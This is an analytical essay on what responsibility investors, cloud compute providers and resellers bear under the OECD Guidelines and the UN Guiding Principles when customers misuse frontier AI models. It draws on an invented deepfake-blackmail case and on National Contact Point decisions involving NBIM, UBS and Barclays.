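# What responsibility investors and cloud partners bear for downstream uses of frontier models

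## What do cause, contribute and directly linked mean, and who stands behind a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them (labs) rely on investors for money, cloud companies for computing power, and resellers to bring the finished model to customers. When a customer uses a model to hurt someone, people usually blame the customer first and then the lab. Under international standards on business conduct, the lab's investors and suppliers also have responsibilities, though usually lighter ones. How much lighter is less settled than the standards' wording suggests.

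These backers come in three kinds. A minority investor owns shares or similar rights in a lab, but not enough to control it. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, became a large minority investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it invested tens of billions of dollars in 2025. A compute provider supplies the chips, data centres or cloud capacity on which a lab trains and runs its models. CoreWeave, an American data-centre company, signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI in March 2025. A distribution partner resells, hosts or embeds a model for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. One company often has several of these roles. Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power. Amazon invests in Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, rents it computing capacity and sells Claude to its own cloud customers.

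Large-scale investment in AI is recent. Venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, and AI accounted for 56% of all venture capital by the third quarter of 2025, according to the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (February 2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

The following case is invented, but it builds on an example of grave harm from the same guidance. A small company buys access to a lab's model from a reseller. It uses the model to turn photographs from women's social media pages into explicit images of the women, then demands money not to publish them. The police eventually find the company, which has no assets. The women then ask what they can expect from everyone else who earned something from the model: the reseller that took the subscription fee, the cloud company whose data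 centres the lab used to train the model, and the fund that owns four percent of the lab.

### Where the test comes from

The usual way of answering these questions goes back to John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist who became the UN's special representative on business and human rights in 2005. Christine Chow recounts in *From Ruggie to Resilience* (2026) that most states had strong reservations about a 2003 UN draft that would have put mandatory human rights obligations on companies. That attempt had just collapsed when Ruggie was appointed. He left the legal duty to protect human rights with states and gave companies a separate responsibility to respect them, which holds whether or not the state fulfils its duty. The result was the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011.

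Governments first adopted the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976, as recommendations to companies operating in or from their countries, and in 2011 added a human rights chapter in line with Ruggie's work. The OECD applies the same test more widely than the UN does, including to the environment, bribery and consumer interests. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2023 update of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, the latest revision added due diligence on the financing, sale and licensing of technology, and on harm from the use of a company's products. Both additions are relevant to the blackmail case, where the harm comes after the sale.

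Neither set of standards is law for companies. The UN states that its principles create no new obligations in international law, and that the responsibility to respect human rights is distinct from legal liability. The OECD (2023) describes observance of the Guidelines as voluntary and not legally enforceable, although the governments that adhere to them make a binding commitment to promote them. What a backer "owes" the women under these standards is therefore what governments expect of it, and a court applying national law may reach a different answer. France in 2017 and the European Union in 2024 wrote parts of the approach into statute, but Chow notes that in February 2026 the EU reduced the number of companies its law covers from more than 6,000 to about 1,300.

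### Three ways to be involved in a harm

The standards use the term "adverse impact" for harm to people, society or the environment on a matter they cover. A company can be involved in such an impact in three ways.

A company causes harm when its own conduct, including a failure to act, is enough to bring about the harm. The OECD gives the example of a developer that trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them and fails to stop the model from leaking that data.

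A company contributes to a harm when its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or when they cause, facilitate or incentivise another party to do so. In its commentary on the Guidelines, the OECD (2023) adds that a contribution must be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones. It is hard to say where that threshold lies for a lab's backers.

A company is directly linked to a harm when it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. In the OECD's example, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from reviewing graphic pictures and get no support. The buyer did not cause this harm, but its product relies on the workers' labelling. A company that stays linked and does nothing may in time become a contributor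 to the harm.

Different duties go with each, as the UN and the OECD set them out. The last column applies them to the blackmail case.

| Involvement | Stop or prevent | Repair | Use leverage on others | In the blackmail case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The harm itself | Yes | The company's own conduct is the problem | The blackmailing company |
| Contribute | Its own part | Yes, for its own part | Yes, to reduce what remains | Possibly the lab or the reseller, if poor safeguards substantially helped the crime |
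| Directly linked | No part of its own to stop | Not required, though it may help | Yes | Probably the fund and the cloud company |

A fund that is only linked to the harm, as in the bottom row, has no duty under either standard to compensate the women, but it does have a duty to try to change how others behave. The OECD says explicitly that direct linkage does not shift responsibility away from the party causing the harm, and this holds even if the blackmailer is bankrupt.

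Chow, who used to run stewardship (managing an investor's dealings with the companies it owns) at HSBC's asset management arm, argues that direct linkage is the category that defines the financial sector's exposure. She says providers of capital rarely cause human rights harm and infrequently contribute to it, but are routinely linked to it. This is a practitioner's generalisation about finance as a whole, and it fits the fund with four percent much better than it fits a company that owns part of a lab, runs its data centres and sells its model.

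A company can be "directly linked" to a harm that is more than one step away, though the word "directly" misleads people about this. The OECD counts relationships beyond the immediate contract, and its list of business relationships includes companies one has invested in, clients, joint venture partners, and entities that license, buy or use one's products. So the fund can be directly linked to the blackmail even if it never dealt with the blackmailer.

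Individual consumers are an exception. The OECD does not generally treat them as business relationships, although a company can still contribute to harm they cause. If the blackmailer had been a consumer with a personal subscription, neither the lab nor the reseller would have had a business relationship with him, and the question would be whether either of them contributed to the harm. The fund would then be linked to the harm only through the lab's conduct, if at all.

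### Leverage and severity

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party causing the harm. Taken literally, this definition suits a lab's backers badly, because a fund manager cannot reform someone who uses the lab's model for blackmail. The fund may be able to press the lab to screen its customers or block sexual images of real people, so for most backers leverage will mean leverage over the lab. The OECD takes the same approach in its AI guidance, where it asks suppliers and investors to engage with high-risk developers about the developers' own precautions.

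The OECD says a company can use its leverage by, for example, raising the issue with senior management or the board, writing expectations into contracts, tying future business to performance, working with other companies, or warning that it may end the relationship. The amount of leverage a company has does not determine whether it caused, contributed to or is directly linked to a harm, so a company with a great deal of influence may be only linked to it. Both the UN and the OECD expect a company with too little leverage to look for ways to get more. The OECD acknowledges that a company may lose much of its ability to see or influence what happens once it has sold a product, which makes checks before and at the point of sale more important.

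Companies decide which harms to deal with first by weighing severity together with likelihood. Severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, and the OECD's examples of grave harm include AI-made explicit images used for harassment and blackmail. Scope is how far the harm reaches, as when a biased system leads a government to cancel financial aid for thousands of families. Irremediability is how hard it is to restore the victims to where they were before. It is high for the explicit images too, because nobody can reliably recall an image once it has spread. Ranking harms matters more for AI than for most products, because a general-purpose system may connect its developer to hundreds or thousands of businesses using it, too many to investigate at once.

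### Six steps of due diligence

Investors already use the phrase "due diligence" for the checks they make before buying something, mainly to protect themselves from a bad purchase. Here it means a continuing process that looks outward, at risks to other people. The OECD divides it into six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms connected with the company's operations, products or services.
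3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done about the harms.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The OECD regards this as aligned with the UN version, which has four elements (assess, act, track, communicate) and handles policy commitments and remedy under separate principles. The steps run at the same time and repeat. The effort expected depends on the company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm. The OECD calls the process "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", which is reasonable for a small supplier but rather lenient for a trillion-dollar cloud company.

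### What a complaint can achieve

The women could take their grievance to a National Contact Point. Each government adhering to the OECD Guidelines must set up one of these offices, and 52 countries have one. Anyone may bring a complaint, formally a "specific instance", about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the office of a country where the company operates or is based. If the office decides that the complaint deserves examination, it offers mediation, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. At the end it publishes a statement, which may contain recommendations, and some offices also state whether the company observed the Guidelines.

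A National Contact Point cannot fine anyone, order compensation or compel a company to take part. OECD Watch, in *About National Contact Points (NCPs)*, a guide for civil society groups, says a good complaint can lead to dialogue, policy changes and remedy, but may achieve none of these because the process is voluntary.

According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the offices received a record 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous high. They closed 56 cases that year, of which 30 had passed the initial assessment. Complaints from individuals had the lowest acceptance rate, at 39%. The offices mediated in 40% of accepted cases, and a quarter of those mediations ended in agreement. Concluded cases took about 29 months on average, compared with an indicative timeline of 12 to 14 months. In that time, a lab would almost certainly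 have replaced the model the women were complaining about.

A published finding can still have effects that the office has no power to impose. In 2009 the British office found that the mining company Vedanta had not adequately consulted an Indigenous community in India. Chow reports that observers widely credited the finding with prompting the Church of England to sell its Vedanta shares. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund had already excluded the company in 2007 on the advice of its ethics council, so the finding was one of several signals to investors. But investors do read these statements, so a complaint against a lab or its backers has some force even when mediation fails.

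### Where the AI guidance places the backers

The OECD's February 2026 guidance tries to apply all this to AI. It sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs to AI development, and the OECD expressly includes providers of capital, compute and cloud services there, alongside data suppliers and chip makers. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems, whatever the distribution channel. Group 3 uses AI in its own operations, products and services, as a bank or a retailer might.

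The fund and a pure compute provider such as CoreWeave belong in Group 1. A cloud company that also hosts a lab's model and runs it for paying customers seems to belong in Group 2 for that part of its business. The OECD allows for this, since the groups overlap and a company should adjust its due diligence to each activity. Whether a company caused a harm, contributed to it or is linked to it still depends on what the company did in the particular case, not on its group.

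The guidance is voluntary, like the Guidelines it interprets. The OECD's 2023 commentary says that guidance of this type should not be the sole basis for a complaint to a National Contact Point, so the women would have to rely on the Guidelines themselves. The OECD expects companies in all three groups to carry out due diligence, but says that most of the guidance's examples concern Group 2. An investor will find some general steps and one box of suggestions, and will have to work out the rest from the three-part test.

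## Does owning a small share of a company bring any responsibility?

The fund that owns four percent of the lab could tell the women in the blackmail case that it controls nothing, since other people run the lab, another company sold the subscription, and the fund has never heard of the blackmailer. Investors with much smaller stakes have made this argument to National Contact Points (NCPs) since 2012, and they have mostly lost on whether a small shareholder has any responsibility. It is harder to say what that responsibility requires of them, especially when they hold shares only because an index includes them, or on behalf of somebody else.

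### A steel plant in Odisha

POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, planned a plant in the Indian state of Odisha that would produce 12 million tonnes of steel a year, with its own power station and port. Four NGO groups objected in October 2012 in *Specific Instance*, written by Lok Shakti Abhiyan, an alliance of Indian grassroots movements, with partners from South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway. They counted about 22,000 people in three village council areas lying mostly inside the site. About three quarters of the land was forest, and the villagers depended on the forest and the coast for food and cash crops. Indian law requires the state to get the informed consent of such communities before taking their forest land, and a government committee had found that the authorities never completed this process. POSCO expected the project to create about 48,000 jobs.

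The NGOs also named two of POSCO's shareholders. These were Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, and ABP, the Dutch pension fund for public employees, together with its manager APG. The NGOs said the harm was directly linked to the investors through their shares, but did not accuse either investor of driving anyone off the land. They asked the investors to press POSCO harder and to publish the minimum conditions on which they would stay invested.

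NBIM held between 0.8% and 0.9% of POSCO. At the end of 2012 the stake was worth 1.42 billion kroner, about 0.04% of the fund's assets, and POSCO was one of 7,427 companies in which the fund owned shares.

In *Complaint regarding POSCO*, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) argued that the Guidelines apply to the companies it invests in, and to their operations and subcontractors, but not to a minority shareholder. The Guidelines describe business relationships as those with business partners, supply chains and other entities directly linked to a company's operations, and NBIM did not think it had any such relationship with POSCO. It also argued that a small shareholder could not be directly linked to harm done by a company or its subsidiary. NBIM did not object to the Guidelines themselves. It based its own work as a shareholder on them and expected the companies in its portfolio to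 follow them.

It is a little awkward to hold thousands of companies to a standard and then claim to be exempt from it. But the textual argument had some basis, because the Guidelines did not mention minority shareholders. The OECD later acknowledged in *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017) that some of the Guidelines' language suits buyers and suppliers better than investors.

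### What the Norwegian office decided

The Norwegian office rejected NBIM's argument on 27 May 2013. According to the Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement* (2013), the Guidelines apply to every sector and make no exception for finance or small shareholders. Their human rights chapter follows the UN Guiding Principles, and the UN human rights office had written a month earlier that nothing in the text of those principles limits them to majority holdings. The Dutch and British offices had reached the same conclusion. How the Guidelines apply to a small shareholder remained an open question.

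The office found that NBIM had breached the Guidelines in two ways. The first breach was procedural, because NBIM had refused to cooperate. It turned down dialogue with the NGOs and chose a written procedure, then declined to answer any of the office's 32 questions, partly on grounds of business confidentiality. The office replied that its rules already protected confidential information. NBIM, however, says that it attended meetings, answered questions about its work as a shareholder and offered to meet again. The two accounts agree on most of the dates but differ over whether a general presentation counts as an answer to specific questions. The office's version is easier to check because the office published its questions with its decision, while NBIM describes its answers only in general terms.

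The other breach matters more for investors in AI. NBIM had no strategy for responding to human rights risks it learned of in its portfolio, except for child labour. The office praised its work on children's rights but said companies should be ready to address "the impacts they have, not just those they find of interest". An investor in AI labs would be open to the same criticism if it had a policy on, say, military uses of AI but none on sexual images.

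In reaching these findings, the office judged only NBIM's policies and its response to serious allegations. It left the investigation of POSCO's conduct in India to its South Korean counterpart. A complainant can therefore show that a shareholder failed to look into possible harm without proving that the company caused any.

NBIM's size was part of its practical difficulty. The office recognized that nobody can study 7,000 companies one by one and did not expect it, especially when a fund copies a market index. It applied the Guidelines' advice to companies with many suppliers, which is to work out where severe harm is most likely and start there. The investor would look at where a company operates, what it makes and its record. After buying shares, it could still put forward shareholder proposals, talk to management or threaten to sell.

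The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, welcomed the decision. IHRB's *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013) picks out the office's remark that leverage is "not a mathematical calculation" that follows from the percentage owned, since small shareholders can act together and over time. (The institute was not quite a bystander, as the office had drawn on a report that it co-wrote.)

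ABP and APG, by contrast, accepted the Dutch office's offer of dialogue, and after the complaint arrived they contacted both the NGOs and POSCO. The case ended in a mediated agreement. Two investors with small holdings in POSCO had faced the same complaint, and the one that agreed to talk received no finding against it. Neither procedure settled whether POSCO had wronged the villagers.

Other groups soon tried to build on the 2013 Norwegian decision. Two trade unions complained about NBIM's shares in the American company Crown Holdings, citing alleged violations of labour rights at its subsidiaries in Canada and Turkey. Campaigners complained about its shares in POSCO and Daewoo International, alleging child and forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton industry. According to the Norwegian NCP's *Norwegian OECD Natl. Contact Point decides not to proceed with case* (2015), the office closed both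 cases in July 2015 without examining them. Its chair, Ola Mestad, explained that revisiting the same questions of principle so soon, while the OECD was still clarifying what it expected of the financial sector, would not make the Guidelines more effective. That is a defensible use of a small office's time, but the 2013 decision brought the next complainants no practical benefit, and it remained unclear what a small shareholder must do.

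### Why the OECD's answer is so broad

John Ruggie, who wrote the UN principles, agreed with the Norwegian office. In an interview excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors*, he said it was established "at the level of principle" that the principles apply to the financial sector, though not in the same way as they apply to a mining company that displaces communities.

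In March 2014, the OECD governments' working party on responsible business conduct approved a paper concluding that a minority shareholding can "in principle" be a business relationship. The working party saw no need for a precise definition and preferred a broad one, because nobody can enforce the Guidelines in court. An investor can fairly reply that a definition chosen for that reason should not carry over into binding law. The Swiss office later also observed that binding rules would need to be much more precise about their scope.

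The OECD went further in 2017, after consulting more than fifty representatives of finance, government and civil society. It said that when a company in an investor's portfolio harms people, the investor is directly linked to the harm in the vast majority of cases. Since this link alone brings no duty to repair the harm, the OECD in effect gave almost every shareholder in such a company a limited responsibility.

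IHRB thinks the word "directly" misled some in the financial sector into supposing that the investor had to be close to the harm itself. In its view, that reading requires ignoring key parts of the OECD's text.

### UBS and a surveillance company

The case closest to AI began in June 2020, when the Society for Threatened Peoples, a Swiss human rights organisation, complained about the Swiss bank UBS over Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance technology. The society said that the Chinese state used Hikvision's technology to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. As with a frontier model, the alleged harm came from how a customer used the product after the sale.

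As a custodian, UBS looked after Hikvision shares that belonged to its clients. It also offered an index fund, which copied a published list of shares instead of choosing its own. The list came from the index company MSCI and covered Chinese companies with good environmental, social and governance ratings. According to the Swiss NCP's *Initial Assessment* (2021), the fund held 4,400 Hikvision shares in 2019, worth $20,682. That was 0.25% of the fund's net assets, which implies a fund of only about $8 million.

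UBS denied any link. It said that the Chinese state, not Hikvision, had committed the alleged violations. It also argued that the Guidelines contain no concept of indirect linkage, so a company is either directly linked to a harm or "not linked at all". Without such a limit, the bank said, financial institutions would have unmanageable responsibilities, and whole industries might lose access to public finance. It added that investors owned the index fund, the fund owned the shares, and UBS was only a service provider.

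The Swiss office split the complaint and agreed with UBS on the part about custody. A bank that holds shares for a client has a relationship with the client, not with the company that issued them, even if the shares are in the bank's name for practical reasons.

On the fund, the office concluded that a business relationship "could not be excluded", and it gave several reasons:

- Hikvision's shares were part of a product that UBS sold, much as a component is part of a manufactured good.
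- Four of the five board members of the fund's management company were UBS staff, which could give the bank some influence over what the fund held.
- People who buy a fund with an ethical label can expect closer checks on human rights.

The office then considered the link between the fund and the surveillance, relying on the ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which had recommended excluding Hikvision. It also reasoned that the fund helped finance Hikvision by buying its shares, and that the Chinese state was an important shareholder.

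The point about finance is the weakest of these, because an index fund buys most of its shares on an exchange from other investors, and the company receives nothing from those trades. The point would be much stronger against an investor in a young company that is raising money. The office's point about the Chinese state's shareholding would not help the women in the blackmail case either, because the blackmailer owns no part of the lab. Still, UBS argued that the user did the harm, not the manufacturer, and this defence did not keep the fund out of the procedure. The assessment was only preliminary, and the office said it had not decided whether UBS had observed the Guidelines.

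By then UBS's fund no longer held the shares, because MSCI had removed Hikvision from its indices on 5 January 2021 in response to an American executive order. The order had led to the withdrawal the complainant wanted from the bank, so withdrawal was no longer a subject for mediation.

The parties met three times between May and August 2021. According to the Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2021), they agreed to keep meeting, and UBS agreed to take a leading role in raising the issue of human rights in index funds across the industry, for example through an investor association. They could not agree on exit clauses, contract terms that would let the bank leave an investment linked to serious abuses. UBS held that only work with index providers could solve the problem, and the society saw this as shifting responsibility to others. Both positions have some merit. A fund that promises to copy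 an index cannot drop a company at will, but the bank writes the fund's terms and could write them differently.

The Society for Threatened Peoples then ended the mediation. In *Complaint proceedings against UBS discontinued*, it called the outcome disappointing and UBS's promises self-evident. It also criticised the Swiss office for making recommendations without ever finding that a company has broken the Guidelines, whereas the Norwegian office had found that NBIM broke them.

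### Shares that a bank holds for someone else

The decision on custody caused sharper disagreement. Two NGOs, BankTrack and OECD Watch, asked the UN human rights office for its view. BankTrack's *Nominee shareholdings* (2021) reports the reply, which did not refer to any particular bank. The office considers that buying and holding shares creates a business relationship with the issuing company, and that this is "no less the case" when a bank does so at a client's request. It reasoned that if banks could avoid scrutiny by holding shares in a client's interest, they would have an incentive to arrange their business that way.

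It recommended that a bank begin with its clients and look into the companies themselves where the risk is high. The bank should first try to influence the client, for instance through contract terms, and approach the company only if that fails. If the bank has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

The UN and Swiss offices were interpreting different texts, but the texts agree on human rights, so it is hard to see why the answers should differ. The UN office has the better argument about incentives. The Swiss office has a point too, since a custodian that gives no advice is more like a warehouse than an investor. The Swiss office kept custody out of the mediation, and its procedure has no appeal, so the contradiction remains.

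### Four banks and two prison companies

In January 2024 BankTrack and two American groups complained about UBS, Barclays, HSBC and the Swiss National Bank. All four had invested in CoreCivic or GEO Group, companies that run private prisons and immigration detention centres in the United States. The complainants alleged, among other things, that the companies forced detained migrants to work under threat of solitary confinement. The holdings were larger than in the Hikvision case. Swissinfo cites an NGO study that put UBS's stake in GEO Group at more than $50 million, close to 3% of the company.

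The Swiss NCP decided in its *Initial Assessment* (2024) that the Guidelines do not apply to the Swiss National Bank, because the bank manages its shares as part of monetary policy and not for business purposes. The Guidelines did apply in the NBIM case, where the investor was also part of a central bank. The difference is that Norway's fund seeks the highest possible return, as a private fund would. The OECD has suggested asking whether a private investor could carry on the same activity. The Guidelines would therefore probably apply to a sovereign fund that buys into a lab for profit.

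Barclays, which held 304,539 shares in CoreCivic and 70,500 in GEO Group in mid-2023, argued that such small holdings did not create a business relationship or give it any leverage. The UK NCP did not accept this as a reason to drop the case. Its *Initial Assessment* (2025) cited the OECD's 2017 paper and observed that Barclays had described its policies without showing that it had applied them to these two companies. All three commercial banks then refused mediation.

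The Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2025), which followed in October, reaches conclusions only about UBS, though people sometimes describe it as a ruling on all four banks. The office recommended that UBS include index funds in its screening for human rights risks, press index providers harder on human rights, and promote work at the OECD to clarify what applies to such funds. UBS had cited its contractual duty to replicate indices and a lack of clear expectations. The complainants said the expectations were clear.

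In the Swiss NCP's *Follow-Up Statement* (July 2026), UBS maintained that any screening of individual companies should happen when the index provider draws up the index. The NCP accepted that a fund manager may be unable to drop a company from an index fund. But it said that responsible conduct includes managing risks in index portfolios too, and that a manager could talk directly to a risky company while keeping its shares. It judged that UBS had taken meaningful steps with index providers but had only partly addressed the other two recommendations.

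The complainants thought even "partly" was too generous. In BankTrack's *Private Prisons complaint* (2026), they say that UBS took no new action, still held the shares, and was the first European commercial bank to refuse an offer of mediation. The British cases against Barclays and HSBC were still undecided at that point.

Trade unions filed another complaint over UBS's shares in the coffee chain Starbucks. The Swiss NCP accepted it in March in its *Initial Assessment* (2026), but said that when the company accused of the harm comes from a country that adheres to the Guidelines, complainants do better to go to that company directly or to the NCP of its own country. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the United States adheres to the Guidelines. The women could still name the fund, but they should expect the office to ask why they had not started with the lab.

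### Four ways of holding a lab

None of these decisions concerned an AI company, and NCP decisions do not bind other NCPs. Still, they make the answer fairly clear for some kinds of shareholder and leave it doubtful for others.

**Direct shares.** An investor that buys a stake from the lab itself, as the four-percent fund may have done, is in NBIM's position but has fewer excuses. It chose the company, and it probably owns shares in a few dozen others, compared with NBIM's seven thousand. Its money went to the lab and paid for building the models, so the Swiss office's argument about funding applies well here, though it was doubtful for Hikvision. If the harm comes through the lab's model and customers, the fund is directly linked to it, however small its stake.

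The manager of a **venture fund** collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and invests it in young companies. The manager might argue, as UBS did, that the fund is a separate legal entity and that the manager only provides a service. That defence did not keep UBS out of the procedure, even though UBS was following a list of companies someone else had chosen. The argument is weaker for a venture manager, which picks every company itself. A pension fund that invests also has a responsibility, but it need not repeat the manager's work. The OECD says one of them can do the screening, provided it does so properly and tells the other, which must judge whether the work is reliable. The pension fund should at least ask what the manager knows about the lab's safeguards.

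An index fund can end up owning part of a lab without anyone at the fund deciding to, once the lab lists its shares and an index provider adds them. Since July 2026 the Swiss office has held that the fund's manager should watch for serious risks and raise them with the company, but need not sell. UBS still disputes that it should screen single companies in such funds. The Swiss office's approach seems workable for a lab, despite the usual objection that an index contains too many companies to examine, because only a handful of them would be developing frontier models and a manager that ranks its holdings by risk would find those quickly. It is also disputed whether a bank that merely keeps the lab's shares for a client has a relationship with the lab. The UN human rights office holds that it does, and the Swiss office disagrees.

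Many people own a small part of an AI lab indirectly, through shares in Microsoft or Amazon. A fund with 0.9% of a company that owns a tenth of a lab has 0.09% of the lab. The size of the stake does not determine whether the fund bears any responsibility, but the extra layer of ownership might. The OECD says that investors may be directly linked to harm that the companies they own shares in "caused or contributed to". If Amazon is only linked to harm done by a Claude user, and did not cause or contribute to it, it is unclear whether Amazon's shareholders are linked to it as well.

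The OECD gives the example of an investor who owns shares in a joint venture. One of the venture's partners uses forced labour in a separate project in which the investor has no stake or other connection. The investor is not directly linked to that forced labour, but learning of it should make the investor look harder at the joint venture. By the same logic, a Microsoft shareholder has no link to what another part-owner of OpenAI does in its unrelated businesses. The example does not settle cases where OpenAI's own models cause the harm, because the shareholder is then connected to it through Microsoft's stake.

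The uncertainty matters less for Microsoft and Amazon than for a company that only owns shares in a lab, because both also sell the labs' models. If the blackmailer got the model through one of their cloud services, the harm involves the listed company's own product. Its shareholders, like any minority investor, can ask how the company screens customers and what it does about abuse, without having to establish anything about its stake in the lab.

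## When does being linked to a harm become contributing to it?

Most of a lab's shareholders are at least linked to the harm its models do, but a link alone doesn't oblige them to repair it. The women in the blackmail case need a backer that contributed to the harm, because it would owe repair for its part. The distinction could cost a backer a good deal of money, yet neither the UN nor the OECD has drawn it very sharply.

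For the OECD a contribution must be substantial, whether a company acts together with others or facilitates or incentivises what they do. To help companies judge that, the OECD listed three factors in its general due diligence guidance of 2018:

- how far the company encouraged the harm, meaning how much its activity raised the risk
- whether the company knew, or should have known, that the harm could happen
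- how far anything the company did actually reduced the risk

In one of its examples, a retailer restricts subcontracting and sets a delivery date it knows is unworkable because similar orders have overrun before. The factory's workers then do excessive overtime. If the retailer took no steps to prevent this, it may be contributing to the harm.

Another example comes closer to investment in a lab. A private equity investor sits on the board of a steel plant and votes against costly equipment for treating the plant's run-off. The untreated run-off then pollutes a community's drinking water. The vote raised the risk, and people who manage steel plants commonly know that untreated run-off pollutes. If the investor had looked into the problem and supported another way of treating the water, its role would have been further from contribution. An AI lab's board could face a similar vote over a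 costly filter that blocks sexual images of real people.

The OECD also says that a business relationship, or an activity that only creates the general conditions in which harm is possible, does not necessarily amount to contribution. Without this limit, investors and cloud partners could be held to contribute to every harm done with a model, since each one depends on someone having paid for the chips.

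Foreseeability will seldom distinguish one backer of a frontier model from another. In its AI guidance, the OECD treats numerous reports of people misusing similar systems as a sign that a harm is foreseeable, and news outlets have widely reported that people use image models to make fake nude images of women they know. Disputes will mostly be about whether the backer raised the risk and whether it did anything to lower it.

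### A surveillance tool and a labelled dataset

The AI guidance gives two scenarios about the same product. Company X makes an AI system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, company laptops and internal chat, and flags behaviour including fatigue and frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company X sells it to Company A, which has a record of unlawful union busting and of monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A uses the system in a warehouse and ends the contracts of people it believes are organising a union.

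The OECD concludes that Company X contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to harm people, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made the harm more likely.

In the other scenario, a university gets access to the system to study worker productivity, then also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to hurt anyone and nothing suggested it was a risky customer.

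This result is generous to Company X. Only the customer and its stated purpose have changed, and the product presumably still lacks the same safeguards. A university is also an employer, and could easily use a system built for watching workers on its own staff. The OECD expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Company X gets the benefit of the doubt for one sale, but it is still linked to what the university does with its product. Once it learns of the misuse, it should press the university to stop, and it would be in a worse position if it renewed the licence without doing so.

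Frontier models, unlike Company X's system, are not intended for anything as harmful as profiling union organisers, so the first of the OECD's reasons will usually not apply. The remaining reasons, the safeguards and the choice of customer, depend mainly on the lab and whoever sells the model. A backer that neither designs the safeguards nor picks the customers can still contribute to a harm, but a complainant has to point to something else it did.

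According to the OECD, if Company Y, the developer of the skin cancer detector, keeps buying labelled images from the same supplier and takes no steps to reduce the risk to the workers there, its link to their distress may become a contribution over time. The OECD does not say how long this takes. This view is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a contribution be substantial, at least when the buyer is small. If Company Y accounts for one percent of the supplier's orders, its inaction makes very little difference to the workers, however long it lasts.

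### Can money contribute?

Banks have disputed this line more than anyone, and the arguments also apply to investors in AI labs. In January 2017 the Thun Group, an informal group of eleven large banks including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on the UN principles. The group argued that banks would generally cause or contribute to harm only through "their own activities", such as their employment practices. If a client used a loan in a way that caused harm, the bank would only be linked to that harm and would not have to remedy it.

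A UN working group, John Ruggie and more than thirty civil society organisations objected to the paper, as BankTrack's *Leading banks under fire for misrepresenting human rights responsibilities* (2017) reports. The *Open letter to Thun Group* (2017) complained that the banks had started by assuming that only half of the relevant principle applied to their lending.

Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, called the banks' reading "arbitrary and inconsistent with the UNGPs", the principles he had written. He described a continuum between contribution and linkage, on which a bank's place depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known, and the quality of any steps it took in response. The banks had defined the answer in advance without considering these factors.

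Ruggie also rejected the banks' idea that a general loan to a company needs less scrutiny than a loan for a specific project. His example was a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. The bank should investigate very thoroughly and impose strict conditions if it goes ahead. If it lends without doing either, it is "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even though its money is not tied to any one prison. Most investment in labs is also general, and by Ruggie's argument that is no defence. But he conceded that the real difficulty for banks lies with clients whose risks are less obvious, and a lab with a popular chatbot and a published safety policy may look like one of those.

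Ruggie also noticed that in the paper's seven hypothetical cases, the banks gathered information, pressed their clients or turned business down, just as they would if they believed they could be found to have contributed to the harm.

In June 2017 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, issued advice in response to a request from BankTrack. BankTrack's *UN office publishes detailed human rights guidance for banks* calls it the office's most detailed guidance for banks up to then. OHCHR said that financing can contribute to a harm and described two ways this happens.

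A bank **incentivises** harm when a specific action or decision makes its client more likely to do it. The office gives the example of a bank that advises a client to cut costs on an infrastructure project even though the cuts make it much more likely that nearby communities will lose their livelihoods.

A bank **facilitates** harm when it knows or should know of a risk and does nothing to get the client to address it. For example, if it finances a project that clearly threatens to displace people by force and never raises the risk with the client, it may have contributed to the displacement. Lending is not the problem in itself, and the office calls it an important service to commerce.

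A bank that takes reasonable steps to prevent a harm is in principle only linked to it, even if it happens anyway. The office explains that contribution depends on what the bank did or failed to do, because otherwise every bank would contribute to every harm its clients caused, no matter how hard the bank had tried to prevent it.

The UN office's approach differs a little from the OECD's. The UN principles don't explicitly require a contribution to be substantial, though the office thinks trivial effects will be excluded in practice. The OECD also gives weight to whether a company's efforts lowered the risk, while the UN office considers whether the steps were reasonable. If an investor insisted on a filter and blackmailers got round it in a week, the investor would have a better defence under the UN's approach.

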